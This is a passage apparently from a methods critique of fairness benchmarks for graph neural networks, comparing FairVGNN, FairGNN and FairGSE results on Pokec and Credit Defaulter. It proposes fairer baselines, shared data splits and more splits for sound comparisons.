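FairVGNN's AUC on Pokec-z was almost the same in the two studies that tested it, at 71.2 and 72.6. It was 7 points above the plain network's in one study and 3 points below in the other, because the plain networks' AUCs differed by more than 11 points. FairGNN's AUC on Pokec-z was 5 points above the plain network's in one study, 4 below in another and 2 above in a third. Depending on the study, a reader could conclude that fairness raises AUC, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

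The studies use different versions of the data and different splits, so some of the differences between their results may not be due to tuning. Their counts of links in Pokec-z range from 617,958 to 1,303,712, though the largest may count each link in both directions. But the plain network's results also vary within Dong and colleagues' own benchmark, where its AUC on Pokec-z is 64.2 in the table of group-fairness methods and 66.5 in the table of individual-fairness methods. They ran each method three times, and the standard deviations of both figures are about half a point, so chance variation between runs does not easily explain the difference.

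In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, the simplest competitors also did well. Only fair models that ignore the links could compete with the paper's new graph methods. The paper attributes some of the weak baseline results to the training procedure.

### What a sound comparison needs

The plain network needs as much tuning as the fair one. In the *FairGSE* experiments, FairGSE's two main weights were tuned, while the competing methods ran with their authors' recommended settings. This is common practice, but it gives the new method an advantage. The comparison should also include a features-only network and, if the goal is equal acceptance rates, a plain network with a separate threshold for each group. Either could be as good as the fair graph network with much less effort.

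Every results table should have a row for accepting everyone and a column for balanced accuracy. Papers could also set each model's threshold so that all models accept the same share of people overall, such as the share of positive labels. This would prevent a model from narrowing its gap by accepting more people than its competitors. The features-only network on Credit Defaulter shows that a mean over five runs can combine four useless models with one ordinary one, so papers should report the result of each run, or at least how many runs ended in trivial predictions.

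All methods should use the same version of the data, the same splits and the same rule for choosing the final model. Versions of a dataset can differ even when they share a name. In the *FairGSE* version of Pokec-n, 51% of labels are positive, compared with 28% in the full graph according to Sasaki's counts. This difference changes both the accuracy of trivial predictions and the meaning of F1.

Five splits are usually too few to detect the differences in question. If the difference in AUC between two methods has a standard deviation of 2 points across splits, its average over five splits has a standard error of 0.9 points, so a real difference of one point would be hard to tell from chance. With 16 splits, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and a one-point difference is just about detectable.

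To test one component, such as a contrastive loss, researchers would compare the same network's curves of accuracy against fairness with and without it. They would tune both versions over the same number of settings and use balanced accuracy to check that neither accepts nearly everyone.
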